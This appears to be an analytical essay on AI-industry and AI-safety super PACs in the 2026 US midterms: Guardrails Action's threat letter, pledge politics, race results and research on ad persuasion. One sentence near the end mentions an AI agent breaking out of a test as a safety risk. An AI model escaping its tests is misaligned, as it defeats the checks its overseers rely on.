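The individuals included Bores, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project. Bores was the only elected official on the list. The right had less representation on the list than at the conference the day before, and many of the names were familiar opponents of the technology industry.

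Neither Guardrails Action nor Guardrails Alliance signed the letter. Its signatories "strongly urged" senators to act but made no threat and did not mention the election, which was seven weeks away.

### Whether Democratic candidates should talk about AI

Consultants were advising Democratic candidates to avoid talking about AI because it might bring attack ads from the industry's super PACs. Many candidates seem to have reached the same conclusion on their own. The Financial Times had observed in the spring that Democrats were strong favorites to win the House but that few had openly provoked the industry.

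In a blunt reply from the left, Common Dreams' *'F\*ck the Consultants'* (2026) quoted a critic on 18 September who called it "wild" that candidates, afraid of ads paid for by a handful of AI billionaires and corporations, were avoiding a hugely important issue on which voters in both parties broadly agreed.

After Bores lost his primary, members of a group they called just "Guardrails" made a similar case in an opinion article for Common Dreams. They wrote that his loss should be "a rallying cry, not a cautionary tale" and argued that Democrats could not quietly accept the industry's money while its super PACs defeated their colleagues one at a time. The group was probably Guardrails Alliance, since its members warned of an "autocratic takeover" in almost the same words Thomas had used at the alliance's launch.

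Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat who ran for the Senate in 2026, doubted that the ads would work as well as candidates feared. He argued in The New Republic's *The TNR Blue Book* that voters now recognize and dislike attempts to buy elections. He also thought that politicians must not wait: "We need to act yesterday." The Bores race does not settle whether his prediction about voters is right.

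The consultants' advice made sense for a single candidate such as Lowell. But if fifty Democrats campaigned for AI rules, Leading the Future could afford an expensive campaign against only a few of them, so each would be fairly safe. However, Lowell has to decide without knowing whether the other forty-nine will speak up, and the first few who do are the easiest targets.

A political party can solve this kind of problem by giving its candidates a common position, so that no one stands out. The Democrats had not done so. Their leaders had provided "almost no directional guidance", according to Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026), and individual proposals, usually from the party's left, had not caught on with other members. This is partly excusable because parties do not normally write new platforms for midterm elections. Without a common position, the remaining way to change Lowell's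 decision was to make staying silent risky too.

### OpenAI's employees and Brockman's $25 million

Some of the strongest pressure on the super PAC Leading the Future came from employees of one of its main donors. At a tense meeting in May, OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC. One of them described the meeting in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

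On 1 June OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave staff a preview of a company blog post, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). The post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), said that no outside political group spoke for the company, that OpenAI had given nothing to any super PAC, and that Greg Brockman and his wife Anna had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. It also said that OpenAI did not direct the group or have any view of its operations. But Transformer reported that one of the super PAC's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say". The two accounts contradict each other, though the operative may have been exaggerating to impress someone.

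Ten days after the post, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He wrote that he felt terrible about how much the group had distracted them. The message was not public until the New York Times published it on 30 September.

Published figures for Brockman's contribution differ because half of the pledged money was never paid. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future had announced $50 million from the couple, half in 2025 and half in 2026, and had told the Times that the second payment would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. Curi later wrote that Brockman had "pulled" a donation out of Leading the Future, but Brockman had declined to make the second payment.

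Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had caused the reversal. The dates support only part of this claim. Brockman sent his message a week before Guardrails Alliance launched and a month before the Hugging Face break-in, so neither can explain his decision in June. The employees' complaints came early enough to have influenced him, but the second payment was already late by the May meeting, so he may have had doubts before then. Later pressure could still have helped keep him to his decision.

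*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported in July that seven people then working at OpenAI had gone on to give more than $215,000 to the other side's super PAC, Guardrails Alliance. This is the best evidence that tech workers were funding the super PAC, as it claimed, but they were not small donors, giving about $31,000 each on average.

The employees had influence because they were hard to replace. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported that competition for top researchers had pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Curi also reported that an OpenAI investor said chief executives had to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. Researchers also took some credit for changes in OpenAI's policy. The company had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and,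 at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California.

An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, telling Curi that staff debate was healthy but that the rapid advance of its technology drove the company's positions. People close to the AI companies said executives now regarded some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it in their favor. All of these explanations could be true. The employees' power also had limits, and on 1 October OpenAI fired three of them for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

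Leading the Future could manage without Brockman's second payment, since Andreessen Horowitz alone had given it $50 million, as Stan noted.

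## The letter of 7 October 2026

In its letter of 7 October 2026, Guardrails Action told politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations, Gold reported. Members of Congress had already received several letters from groups worried about AI. The April letter from the Tech Oversight Project's coalition and the September letter to the Senate had asked for action without threatening anyone who refused.

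That gives one condition and one consequence. There was probably more to the letter, because the headline on Gold's story refers to "demands" and to "progressive groups", both in the plural. Several basic facts about it remain unconfirmed:

- which organizations signed it, and whether they were all members of the coalition
- which politicians received it, and whether they included senators who were not up for election
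- what the separate demands were
- what a politician had to do to count as committed, and by what date
- what the opposition would consist of

Demands from other groups' letters can't reliably fill these gaps, because groups that broadly agree about AI often ask for different things. For example, Design It For Us wants auditors embedded in AI companies, a demand that does not appear in the September letter.

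The coalition's own record is a safer guide, though it is short. In June the coalition signed the letter against the Obernolte-Trahan preemption bill. A copy of that letter from Check My Ads, an online advertising watchdog, lists Guardrails Action among the signatories. The coalition therefore already existed under its own name and publicly opposed preemption on the day the super PAC Guardrails Alliance launched.

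Guardrails Alliance is missing from that part of the list, where it would appear alphabetically. Its absence is only weak evidence that the two were separate organizations, because a super PAC has little reason to sign a lobbying letter even if a sister group does. Nearby signatories include the Communications Workers of America, Food & Water Watch and Chorus America. Few of them work mainly on frontier models, and a group could oppose the June bill over deepfakes or chatbots without any view on how to test frontier models.

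### What a politician would have had to support

A commitment to "safety regulations" could mean many different votes. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), published two days after the letter, described competing proposals from Democrats. One would create a federal agency to set standards, with an emergency switch to shut models down. Another dealt with liability, and a third would ban superintelligent AI. A member of Congress could support any one of these, oppose the other two and still say she had committed to safety regulation. She could say the same after voting for the Obernolte-Trahan bill, which Guardrails Action had asked Congress to reject.

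The September letter left less room. ARI (2026) published its three requirements, and each one translates into votes:

1. **Standards set by government.** A senator would have to vote for a bill that gives the government the power to write safety standards and enforce them. A bill that only made companies publish their own safety plans would not be enough.
2. **Independent evaluation.** She would have to support compulsory audits, by outsiders, of both finished models and the work of developing them.
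3. **A floor for the states.** She would have to oppose any bill that exchanged strong state laws for weaker federal ones, even if she liked the rest of it.

Guardrails Action's reported request overlaps with the first of these, since the government can normally enforce a regulation. There is nothing to compare on evaluation. The coalition had taken a similar position on preemption in June, but that does not show it repeated the demand in October. This evidence does not establish whether its demands were stricter than the September ones. The threat was new, and so was the audience, because the September letter went to senators working on a bill and the October letter went to politicians a few weeks before an election.

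| Letter or petition | Addressed to | Request | How an outsider could check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tech Oversight Project, April | Democrats in Congress endorsed by Leading the Future | Disavow the endorsement | Look for a public statement |
| Demand Progress, June | Congressional leaders of both parties | Reject the Obernolte-Trahan bill | See whether they let it advance |
| ARI, September | All senators | Put three requirements into any federal AI law | Compare the text of the bill with the list |
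| Design It For Us, petition | Congressional leaders | Pass an AI safety law before 2027 | See whether one passes in time |
| Guardrails Action, October | Politicians | Commit to safety regulations | Unclear without a definition of "commit" |

### How a conditional threat works

A threat like this can change what a candidate does only if she knows what the group wants and can give it in a way the group can see. She also has to believe that refusing will hurt her and that the group will notice if she later breaks her word.

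The threatened loss of votes does not have to be large to give a candidate reason to sign. Pat Lowell, the invented House candidate, is deciding whether to sign a pledge for AI safety rules. Her campaign manager guesses that signing would raise the chance of an attack by the industry's super PACs by 2 percentage points, and that such an attack would take 3 points off her vote. Signing would therefore lose her 0.06 points on average. If she refuses, he guesses there is a 20% chance that volunteers will campaign against her and take half a point off her vote, an average loss of 0.1 points. She should therefore sign, even though the volunteers could do far less damage than the ads.

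But suppose there is a 15% chance that the volunteers will oppose her even if she signs, because they dislike her views on something else. Refusing now adds only 5 percentage points to the risk, an expected loss of 0.025 points of her vote, so she should keep quiet. The group is as strong as before, but it has lost its influence over her because it can't promise to leave her alone if she signs.

That is awkward for a progressive coalition. A Republican who signed would probably expect the coalition to oppose him anyway, over taxes or immigration. A Democrat, by contrast, has reason to doubt that a progressive group would campaign against her in a close general election, because doing so would help a Republican who may have promised even less on AI.

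Such a threat is most believable in a primary, where progressives can replace one Democrat with another. By 7 October nearly all the 2026 primaries were over, and most House members would not face another until 2028, so a letter meant to threaten Democrats would have been more effective in January. California was an exception, because its top two primary candidates advance to the general election whatever their party, which means a Democrat can face a challenger from the left in November. Representative Jimmy Gomez faced a democratic socialist that month, according to Curi.

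It is also unclear what Guardrails Action could have done against any candidate. Nothing is publicly established about its budget or membership. The word "mobilized" suggests people more than money, perhaps canvassing, phone calls or protests at a candidate's events. These can matter in a close race, but they are hard to organize in 27 days without an existing list of volunteers in the right districts.

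The $1.2 million of advertising that Guardrails Alliance announced that morning does not appear to have been the threat being carried out. The three targets had no chance to comply first, unless they had received the letter well before Semafor reported it. Guardrails Alliance also said it chose them because the industry's super PACs supported them. A candidate with that support could have promised to back every safety rule and still been targeted.

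Other groups showed that AI could be used as a campaign issue against sitting members. Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*, reported on 29 October that Democrats were spending $4 million on ads against Republican incumbents in four competitive House districts, about $1 million per race and enough for a campaign to notice. No evidence connects those ads to the letter, but a Republican deciding how to answer Guardrails Action would not have cared much who paid for them.

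Politicians' promises would have been hard to check in the short run. Hashim and Irwin predicted that none of the Democratic proposals would pass in 2026, so a promise to vote for one might go untested for months. Cosponsorship is a quicker test for sitting members, because it takes only a signature and is public. Challengers cannot cosponsor bills, but they can name one they would support, which commits them to more than a general statement does.

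Preemption is harder to police. Party leaders can attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense bill, and a member can vote for the package and say she was voting for soldiers' pay. Guardrails Action would have had to decide in advance whether that counted as breaking a promise. If it decided afterward, politicians would suspect it of favoring its allies.

### Two older pledges

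American campaigners have been asking candidates to sign pledges for decades. The best-known example is the Taxpayer Protection Pledge, which Americans for Tax Reform, a group led by the conservative activist Grover Norquist, has promoted since the 1980s. Members of Congress who sign it promise to oppose any increase in income tax rates, and to oppose cuts to deductions and credits unless lower rates make up the difference. The group publishes signers' names, and anyone can check the promise against votes in Congress.

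Signers have mostly kept the pledge. In 1993 no Republican in either chamber voted for President Clinton's budget, which raised taxes, and by 2012 almost every Republican in Congress had signed the pledge. This doesn't prove that the pledge caused their votes, because Republicans who disliked taxes were the most likely to sign, and many would have voted the same way without it.

The fear of punishment had a famous precedent. George H. W. Bush promised no new taxes in his 1988 campaign, accepted a budget deal in 1990 that raised the top rate, and lost the presidency two years later. A recession and a strong third candidate, Ross Perot, also hurt him, but Republicans remembered the broken promise, and Norquist's group could cite it for years.

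The pledge was harder to apply on 1 January 2013. Large tax cuts had expired at midnight, and Congress voted that day on a bill to restore most of them while leaving the top rate higher than before. Americans for Tax Reform decided that the 85 House Republicans who voted for the bill had not broken the pledge, because by then the bill technically cut taxes. This reading was defensible, but it was also convenient, since the group would otherwise have had to turn on 85 of its allies at once. Even a short, precise pledge that had been in use for 25 years still needed someone to interpret it.

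The No Fossil Fuel Money pledge, which environmental groups have promoted since the late 2010s, concerns donations instead of votes. Signers promise not to take contributions over $200 from the executives, lobbyists or PACs of oil, gas and coal companies. Campaigns have to report their larger donors and their employers to the FEC, so outsiders can check whether signers keep this pledge too, with some work.

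Organizers took Beto O'Rourke, the Texas Democrat who ran for the Senate in 2018, off their list of signers that December after finding larger donations from oil and gas executives in his filings. He signed again in 2019, when he was running for president, and returned the donations that broke the rule. The organizers had no super PAC to use against him, but publicly removing him from the list seems to have been enough, at least for a candidate who needed the votes of Democrats who cared about the climate.

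Joe Biden signed the pledge in 2019 and later attended a fundraiser whose hosts included a co-founder of a natural gas company. His campaign argued that the pledge did not cover the co-founder because he was not an executive there. As president, Biden approved the Willow oil project in Alaska in 2023, which angered many climate campaigners. The approval went against his campaign promise to end new drilling on federal land, but it did not break the pledge, which covered only donations.

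Both pledges commit politicians to refusing something. A signer can keep the tax pledge by voting no, whatever everyone else does, and can keep the fossil fuel pledge by returning a check. A promise to support AI safety regulation is harder to keep because it requires a bill, a majority and some agreement about what the bill should contain. It is also harder to judge, because a signer who does nothing can say that the right bill never came up.

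In AI policy, the closest equivalent to the tax pledge would be a promise to vote against any federal law that overrides stronger state AI laws. Guardrails Action made a similar demand when it signed the June letter. A pledge to refuse the industry's help would be easy to understand but weaker, because a candidate could disavow an endorsement from Leading the Future and still vote however she liked. The Tech Oversight Project had asked Democrats in Congress in April to disavow the group's endorsements.

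### Replies to the letter

There is no confirmed reply to the letter from any candidate, party or other AI safety group, or from Leading the Future. Curi's article on Guardrails Alliance does not mention the letter.

Leading the Future says it supports federal regulation, so a candidate it backed could have promised to support "AI safety regulation" without contradicting the group. Any disagreement would have appeared only when someone asked whether the rules would be binding or whether states could go further.

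We could not infer much from a candidate's silence either, because campaigns receive many questionnaires and pledges in October and ignore most of them. Norquist's group deals with this by publishing a list of signers, so anyone can see which candidates are missing. We don't know whether Guardrails Action published such a list. Without one, voters in Lowell's district could not have told whether she had refused, had never received the letter, or had agreed in private.

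### Does populist pressure make for bad AI policy?

Some people who take the risks of AI seriously dislike this kind of campaign. Séb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, wrote that he was disappointed that parts of the AI policy world had "felt so comfortable with populism" and were happy to sacrifice important norms and principles to advance their aims. Hashim and Irwin quoted him two days after the letter became public, though he did not refer to the letter in that remark. He also complained that people in AI safety read the same things and share the same friends, and so make the same mistakes, but he criticized opponents of AI safety too, for not engaging honestly with the risks.

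The worry about a letter like this one is that a politician under threat will look for the quickest way to end the threat. She has little reason to find out which audits work, or whether a rule would catch a dangerous model. If the request is vague, a weak law with an impressive name will satisfy it. If the request is specific but wrong, she may vote for it anyway, and when many legislators accept the same bad idea in the same month, it is hard to change their minds later.

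Wimbish and Dayen (2026) objected from the left three weeks before the letter, in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article in the progressive magazine The American Prospect. They asked why Democrats were panicking when they "could just use existing laws". They also suggested that the real reason for a slowdown might be financial, because Anthropic and OpenAI were spending investors' money very fast and a pause could suit them. If so, frightened politicians might end up helping the companies they meant to restrain.

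In November, California used existing law to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, without waiting for Congress to pass an AI safety act. But the suit came four months after the break-in. A court can order a company to pay for damage or change its conduct, whereas the senders of the September letter wanted outsiders to examine models before companies used them. Suing afterward may be good enough for accidents that a company can repair, but it is a poor answer to the catastrophic risks that the letter's signatories had in mind.

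A threat from progressives also does little to win over Republicans. Hashim and Irwin pointed out that even if Democrats controlled both chambers, nothing would pass without some Republican votes. Adam Thierer, who favors preemption, said there would be no national framework unless Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to chair the Commerce Committee, got serious about overriding state laws on frontier models. A campaign that makes Democrats promise never to override those laws could leave the country with no federal law. Opponents of preemption might reasonably reply that no law is better than a weak one that cancels California's, but going without a federal law would still be a real drawback.

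The best reply to the populism objection came from Guardrails members writing in Common Dreams in July, before the letter. They argued that the industry was already pressing politicians hard, mostly out of public view. OpenAI had nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, to $2.22 million, and Anthropic had almost tripled its own, to $3.53 million. Together with Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, the two companies had retained 234 lobbyists for AI policy within six months. If voters stay quiet, politicians still face pressure on AI policy from these lobbyists.

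Some of the article's numbers are less reliable than its argument. The writers said 234 lobbyists was about one for every 1.5 members of Congress, but Congress has 535 voting members, so the ratio is closer to one for every 2.3. The spending figures also don't show what the companies wanted. Anthropic spent more on lobbying than OpenAI, and it had also given $20 million to a network that supports AI safety rules.

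The letter also said that voters in both parties overwhelmingly want guardrails on AI, and cited a Johns Hopkins poll in which a broad majority supported regulation. Such support is a good reason for politicians to treat the subject as urgent, but it does little to help them choose between a licensing agency and a liability law, because people can want guardrails without having an opinion on either.

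The objection is strongest when campaigners use public anger to settle technical details, and weakest when they use it to make politicians address the subject. A coalition can reduce the danger by asking for something that specialists have already worked out. The September signatories included researchers who study loss of control, and their three requirements left the details of testing to a regulator. If Guardrails Action asked for the same things, its threat supported a fairly careful proposal. If it asked only for a commitment to "safety regulations", a frightened candidate could have satisfied it by backing almost any bill.

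## The advertising campaign and the November results

On 7 October 2026, Guardrails Alliance announced that it would spend $1.2 million against three House candidates backed by Leading the Future. They were Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana's 1st District; Jay Feely, a Republican in Arizona's 1st; and Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in California's 34th. All three lost. Democrats also won control of Congress that week, as Chow reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), so it is hard to tell whether the ads contributed to their defeats.

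### Where the $1.2 million went

Curi reported that these were the super PAC's first general election ads and that the money went to digital ads, YouTube and streaming television. Her article gives a total for the three races but not the amount spent on each. The average is $400,000 per race, but the group could have put most of the money into one district.

The whole campaign cost less than 1% of the $140 million that Leading the Future had raised, but it was less hopeless than that comparison suggests, because Leading the Future kept most of its money out of these races. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Its Republican arm, American Mission, spent $590,428 to support Flint, about one and a half times Guardrails Alliance's average. Some of the industry's help for Flint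 came during his primary, when Leading the Future paid for broadcast, cable, digital and mail ads, according to Fox News.

Guardrails Alliance also spent $612,000 against a fourth candidate, Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina's 1st District who lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis. Leading the Future had spent $509,000 to help her win her primary, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Buckhout was not among the targets announced on 7 October, so Guardrails Alliance either found more money later that month or moved some of the $1.2 million. Either way, it must have raised a good deal since the end of June, when it held nearly $400,000, according to *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026).

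Curi reported where the ads would run but not what was in them. Flint's defeat is at least weak evidence that AI safety can hurt a Republican if the ads were about him letting AI companies avoid safety rules, but it is no evidence about AI if they were about health care. Leading the Future often left AI out of its ads. The Texas Tribune (2026) described one supporting a Texas candidate named Gober that did not mention the technology. Ads like that can still deter other politicians, because a candidate who fears losing doesn't much care which issue an attack is about.

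### Montana and Arizona

Sam Forstag, a 32-year-old union leader and smokejumper (a firefighter who parachutes into wildfires), declared victory over Flint just after midnight (Thomas, *Democrat Sam Forstag Declares Victory in Montana's Western U.S. House Race*, 2026), but White still listed the race as too close to call the next morning. Montanans had last elected a Democrat to the House in 1994, though *Democrat Sam Forstag claims victory over Flint in Western House flip* (Mabie and Fairbanks, 2026) described the district as "highly competitive".

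Flint had won his primary with Donald Trump's backing, according to KPAX's *Aaron Flint speaks on his election victory* (2026). Trump's backing probably helped him in June but hurt him in November. Truthout reported that Montanans also voted overwhelmingly to ban corporate money from political campaigns. An ad about Flint's ties to the AI industry would therefore have had a receptive audience, but it would also have told these voters something they were already inclined to believe.

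In Arizona, the Associated Press declared Amish Shah the winner over Feely two days after the vote. Shah is an emergency room doctor and former state legislator who had narrowly lost the same seat two years earlier, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Amish Shah wins election to U.S. House* (2026). David Schweikert, who beat him then, had given up the seat to run for governor, so Feely, a former professional football kicker, had none of an incumbent's advantages.

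Political experts had already predicted that the district would lean Democratic, as Ryman reported in *Democrat Amish Shah holds commanding lead over Republican Jay Feely* (2026). Shah also had help from a much bigger spender, the Democrats' main super PAC for House races, which launched television ads in 34 districts on 13 October (House Majority PAC, *HMP Launches New Ads*). Its ad in Shah's district accused Feely of putting Trump ahead of Arizonans and had nothing to do with AI. If an ad moved votes there, it was at least as likely to be that one.

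The national swing to Democrats was large enough to explain both results without help from Guardrails Alliance. By White's account, Democrats won Senate races in South Carolina, Texas, Iowa and Kansas, all states that usually elect Republicans. In such a year, it would have been surprising for a Republican to hold a House district that leaned Democratic. Montana was a bigger upset than Arizona, but a smaller one than Kansas.

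### Gomez and the challenger from the left

The swing cannot explain the result in Los Angeles, where both candidates were Democrats. *AIPAC-Funded House Dem Loses to DSA-Backed Challenger in California* (Walker, 2026) reports that Angela Gonzales-Torres led Gomez by 18.4 percentage points with 74% of the vote counted. Every major network had called the race for her by then, though the final margin may differ because California counts many mail ballots late.

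Supporters of AI regulation could cite this race as their strongest example. Gomez, the incumbent, had accepted the industry's support, and voters who would never have elected a Republican replaced him with someone further left. Punchbowl News described the race as an "AI proxy battle". Gomez was also one of the five Democrats whom the Tech Oversight Project had asked in April to disavow Leading the Future.

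Gomez had other problems, though. Walker reported that the House Ethics Committee had opened an investigation earlier in the year into allegations of sexual abuse against him. Such an investigation is a serious handicap for any incumbent, even without a finding of wrongdoing. Gomez had also received money from AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobby, at a time when the war in Gaza had split Democratic voters. Gonzales-Torres had a long record as an antiwar activist.

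She also had the backing of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA). At least six DSA-endorsed candidates won seats in Congress that week, and Guardrails Alliance had announced ads in only one of their races. Her platform included affordable housing, Medicare for All and the abolition of ICE. Each of these probably mattered more to most Los Angeles voters than who tests frontier models. Gomez might well have lost even if Leading the Future had never existed.

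Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, another of the five Democrats on the April list, kept his seat. According to White's *Election results*, super PACs from the AI and crypto industries spent $512,385 to support him. The race was rated Solid Democratic, and he was not one of Guardrails Alliance's October targets. A campaign against him would have been a better test of whether the AI issue alone could unseat a Democrat, but it would almost certainly have failed.

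### How to count the industry's wins and losses

After the election, a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future imitated, told an industry newsletter that the PAC's network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026) concluded in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the same network had mostly failed.

They hardly disagree about the facts. White's own figures for Fairshake add up to 84 wins in 92 races, nearly the same record. The difference comes from the kind of race. White sorts general elections by their pre-election ratings and counts only those rated Toss-up or Lean as competitive. In races rated Likely or Solid, she counts money for the favorite as backing a likely winner. She scores primary money separately, by who won the primary.

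| Count | Whose money | Which races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | Fairshake's crypto network | Every race it spent in | 86 wins in 93 |
| White, 13 November | The same network | Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 wins in 74 |
| White, 13 November | The same network | Competitive, including primaries | 10 wins in 18 |
| White, 4 November | Crypto and AI super PACs together | Competitive general elections called by that morning | 9 losses in 12 |

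Her method is better for judging whether the money changed anything. For example, the two industries' super PACs spent $150,000 supporting Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican whose seat was rated Solid Republican. In a tally like Fairshake's, his win counts as much as a Senate win in a swing state. Such spending may be worthwhile for the goodwill it earns from a member, but it doesn't show that the donor can defeat anyone.

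Four races were still undecided when White published her first count on 4 November. Three were Guardrails Alliance's original targets, and the fourth was Michigan's 4th District, where Fairshake had supported the Republican Bill Huizenga. The candidates backed by Leading the Future or Fairshake lost all four, so the industries' record in competitive races got worse after that count, although White treats races with substantial money on both sides as mixed.

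Her combined figures are a poor guide to AI spending alone. Crypto accounted for $170 million of the two industries' $250 million. On 4 November White put spending on the losing side of competitive races at $74.7 million, but more than $64 million of this was crypto money spent in a failed effort to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. The other eight losing efforts accounted for less than $11 million combined.

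White's category of AI money also includes groups that opposed each other. In Colorado's 8th District, Manny Rutinel unseated the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, after Public First's network spent $600,000 against Evans. White counted this race as a win for the industries' side, but noted that Leading the Future would be unlikely to see it as a shared victory.

### The record of the AI super PACs

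AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan, who took the figure from White's tracker. Sledge found from FEC records and race ratings that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, the races that could decide control of Congress.

Leading the Future's network spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews. Andrews had called her "Data Center Darline". Public First, a network that has received money from Anthropic, described the election as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

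Public First had an obvious interest in that reading, and its own candidates did not do especially well either. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win the Republican primary in Alabama's 2nd District. Marques lost in November to the Democrat Shomari Figures, even though state officials had redrawn the district to favor Republicans.

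This comparison is the best available check on the theory that voters were punishing opponents of AI rules. If they were, Republicans supported by Public First should have done noticeably better than Republicans supported by Leading the Future. There were too few close races to rule out a modest difference, and the two networks may have chosen different kinds of districts. But both groups of Republicans mostly lost, so their party label is the more likely cause.

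The industry's main success was in the June primary in New York's 12th District, and it looks less impressive with later figures. Stan put Leading the Future's spending against Alex Bores at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. If those totals are right, the side that wanted stronger rules lost despite spending nearly twice as much. Leading the Future's campaign warned other legislators, but it did not produce a nominee who opposed regulation, since the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

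Technology companies did better in races for the California Legislature. At least nine Democrats they supported won seats, according to Wolffe's *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (2026). KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* reports that analysts attributed most of these wins to the companies choosing safe Democratic districts, though the real contest there is over which Democrat will hold the seat. These nine will vote on AI bills in the state that passed the first major law on frontier models, so they may matter more to developers than one lost House seat in Montana.

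Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October, before the election, that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future pulled back in the final weeks of the campaign because of concern that its support would hurt candidates, according to *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion piece in In These Times. Two organizers who campaigned against the industry wrote the piece, but its account fits the small amounts that Sledge found in contested races.

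### What voters thought about AI and data centers

Support for AI rules was broad well before the 2026 incidents. In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI development slowed. The same year, the Pew Research Center found that 58% worried the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried it would go too far.

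These surveys don't show how anyone voted. A person can favor AI rules but choose a candidate because of rents, abortion or the war with Iran.

The closest thing to a measure of AI's effect on votes for Congress is a poll reported by the Wall Street Journal. According to In These Times, 56% of voters in the poll cited data centers as a key issue in deciding whom to support. Data centers are the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. The figure probably overstates how many votes depended on the issue. Voters can call many issues "key" when a pollster asks about them, and a Democrat who dislikes data centers may have voted for her party's candidate anyway.

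Ballot measures are better evidence because voters decide on the subject directly, without the influence of candidates' party labels. Stan reported that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 measures on the same day. Even if opponents were better at getting such questions onto the ballot, a result that lopsided can't be chance.

Much of the anger was about electricity bills. Make the Road Action, whose leaders wrote the In These Times article, surveyed voters in northeastern Pennsylvania and found that more than 77% were worried about the growth of data centers, especially its effect on their bills. The group was campaigning at the time, so it was not a neutral pollster. Its canvassers also heard concerns about job losses and technology companies' work for immigration enforcement.

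Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Democratic strategists also saw an opportunity in this anger. According to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026), the $4 million of ads against four Republican incumbents apparently came from a new super PAC, Tomorrow Together, whose founders thought voters were angrier about AI than either party realized. It spent two and a half times as much per race as Guardrails Alliance did on average.

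Opposition to data centers is only a partial substitute for support for AI safety. A rule that makes developers pay for new power lines would satisfy many voters in Pennsylvania but do nothing about an AI agent that breaks out of a test. A member of Congress who opposed every data center in her district could vote against independent audits without complaint from most people who dislike data centers.

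Will Lawrence, who unseated the Republican Tom Barrett in Michigan's 7th District, tried to join the two subjects. He ran on what the In These Times article calls an AI accountability platform, covering household costs, jobs and safety. Barrett had voted to stop states from regulating AI. Lawrence talked about AI throughout his campaign in a swing district and won, which many consultants had doubted a Democrat could do. It is unclear whether he won because of it, since so many Democrats beat Republican incumbents that year.

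### What $400,000 of advertising can do

Research on campaigns gives a rough idea of how much the ads could have mattered. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In these experiments, researchers work with a real campaign to choose at random who receives its mail, calls or visits, then compare how those people vote with how people it didn't contact vote. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the effect of this contact on vote choice in general elections was zero.

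They found three exceptions. Campaigns could change minds in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. Early contact also had an effect, but it faded before election day. And persuasion sometimes worked when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign identified voters who would care about it. The last exception was Guardrails Alliance's best hope against Flint and Feely, because opposing AI rules is unpopular. Its ads would have had to mention that position and reach the voters who cared about it.

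Most of the 49 experiments tested mail, phone calls and canvassing, so they are a weaker guide to video ads. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) studied broadcast ads between 2000 and 2018, partly by comparing neighboring counties that saw different numbers of ads because they were in different television markets. It found that ads affected results, mainly by changing minds, and that the effects were much larger in lower-profile races than in presidential ones. Voters know less about a House candidate than about a presidential candidate, so an ad is more likely to tell them something new.

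This is more encouraging for a small super PAC. Flint and Feely were not incumbents, and many voters may have known little about their views. But Guardrails Alliance bought streaming and online ads instead of broadcast time, and the evidence for online ads is less promising. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) tested an $8.9 million social media campaign among two million voters in the 2020 presidential election. After eight months of ads against Trump, they found no effect on average turnout. Voters who leaned toward Biden became 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote, and those who leaned toward Trump about 0.3 points less likely. The study didn't measure whom people voted for, so it doesn't rule out that the ads changed some votes.

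Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House district and $400,000 of ads reaches half of them. If the ads persuade one in every hundred of those voters to switch candidates, 1,500 votes change sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 3,000 votes, or 1 percentage point. Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that one in a hundred is a high estimate for a general election between a Democrat and a Republican.

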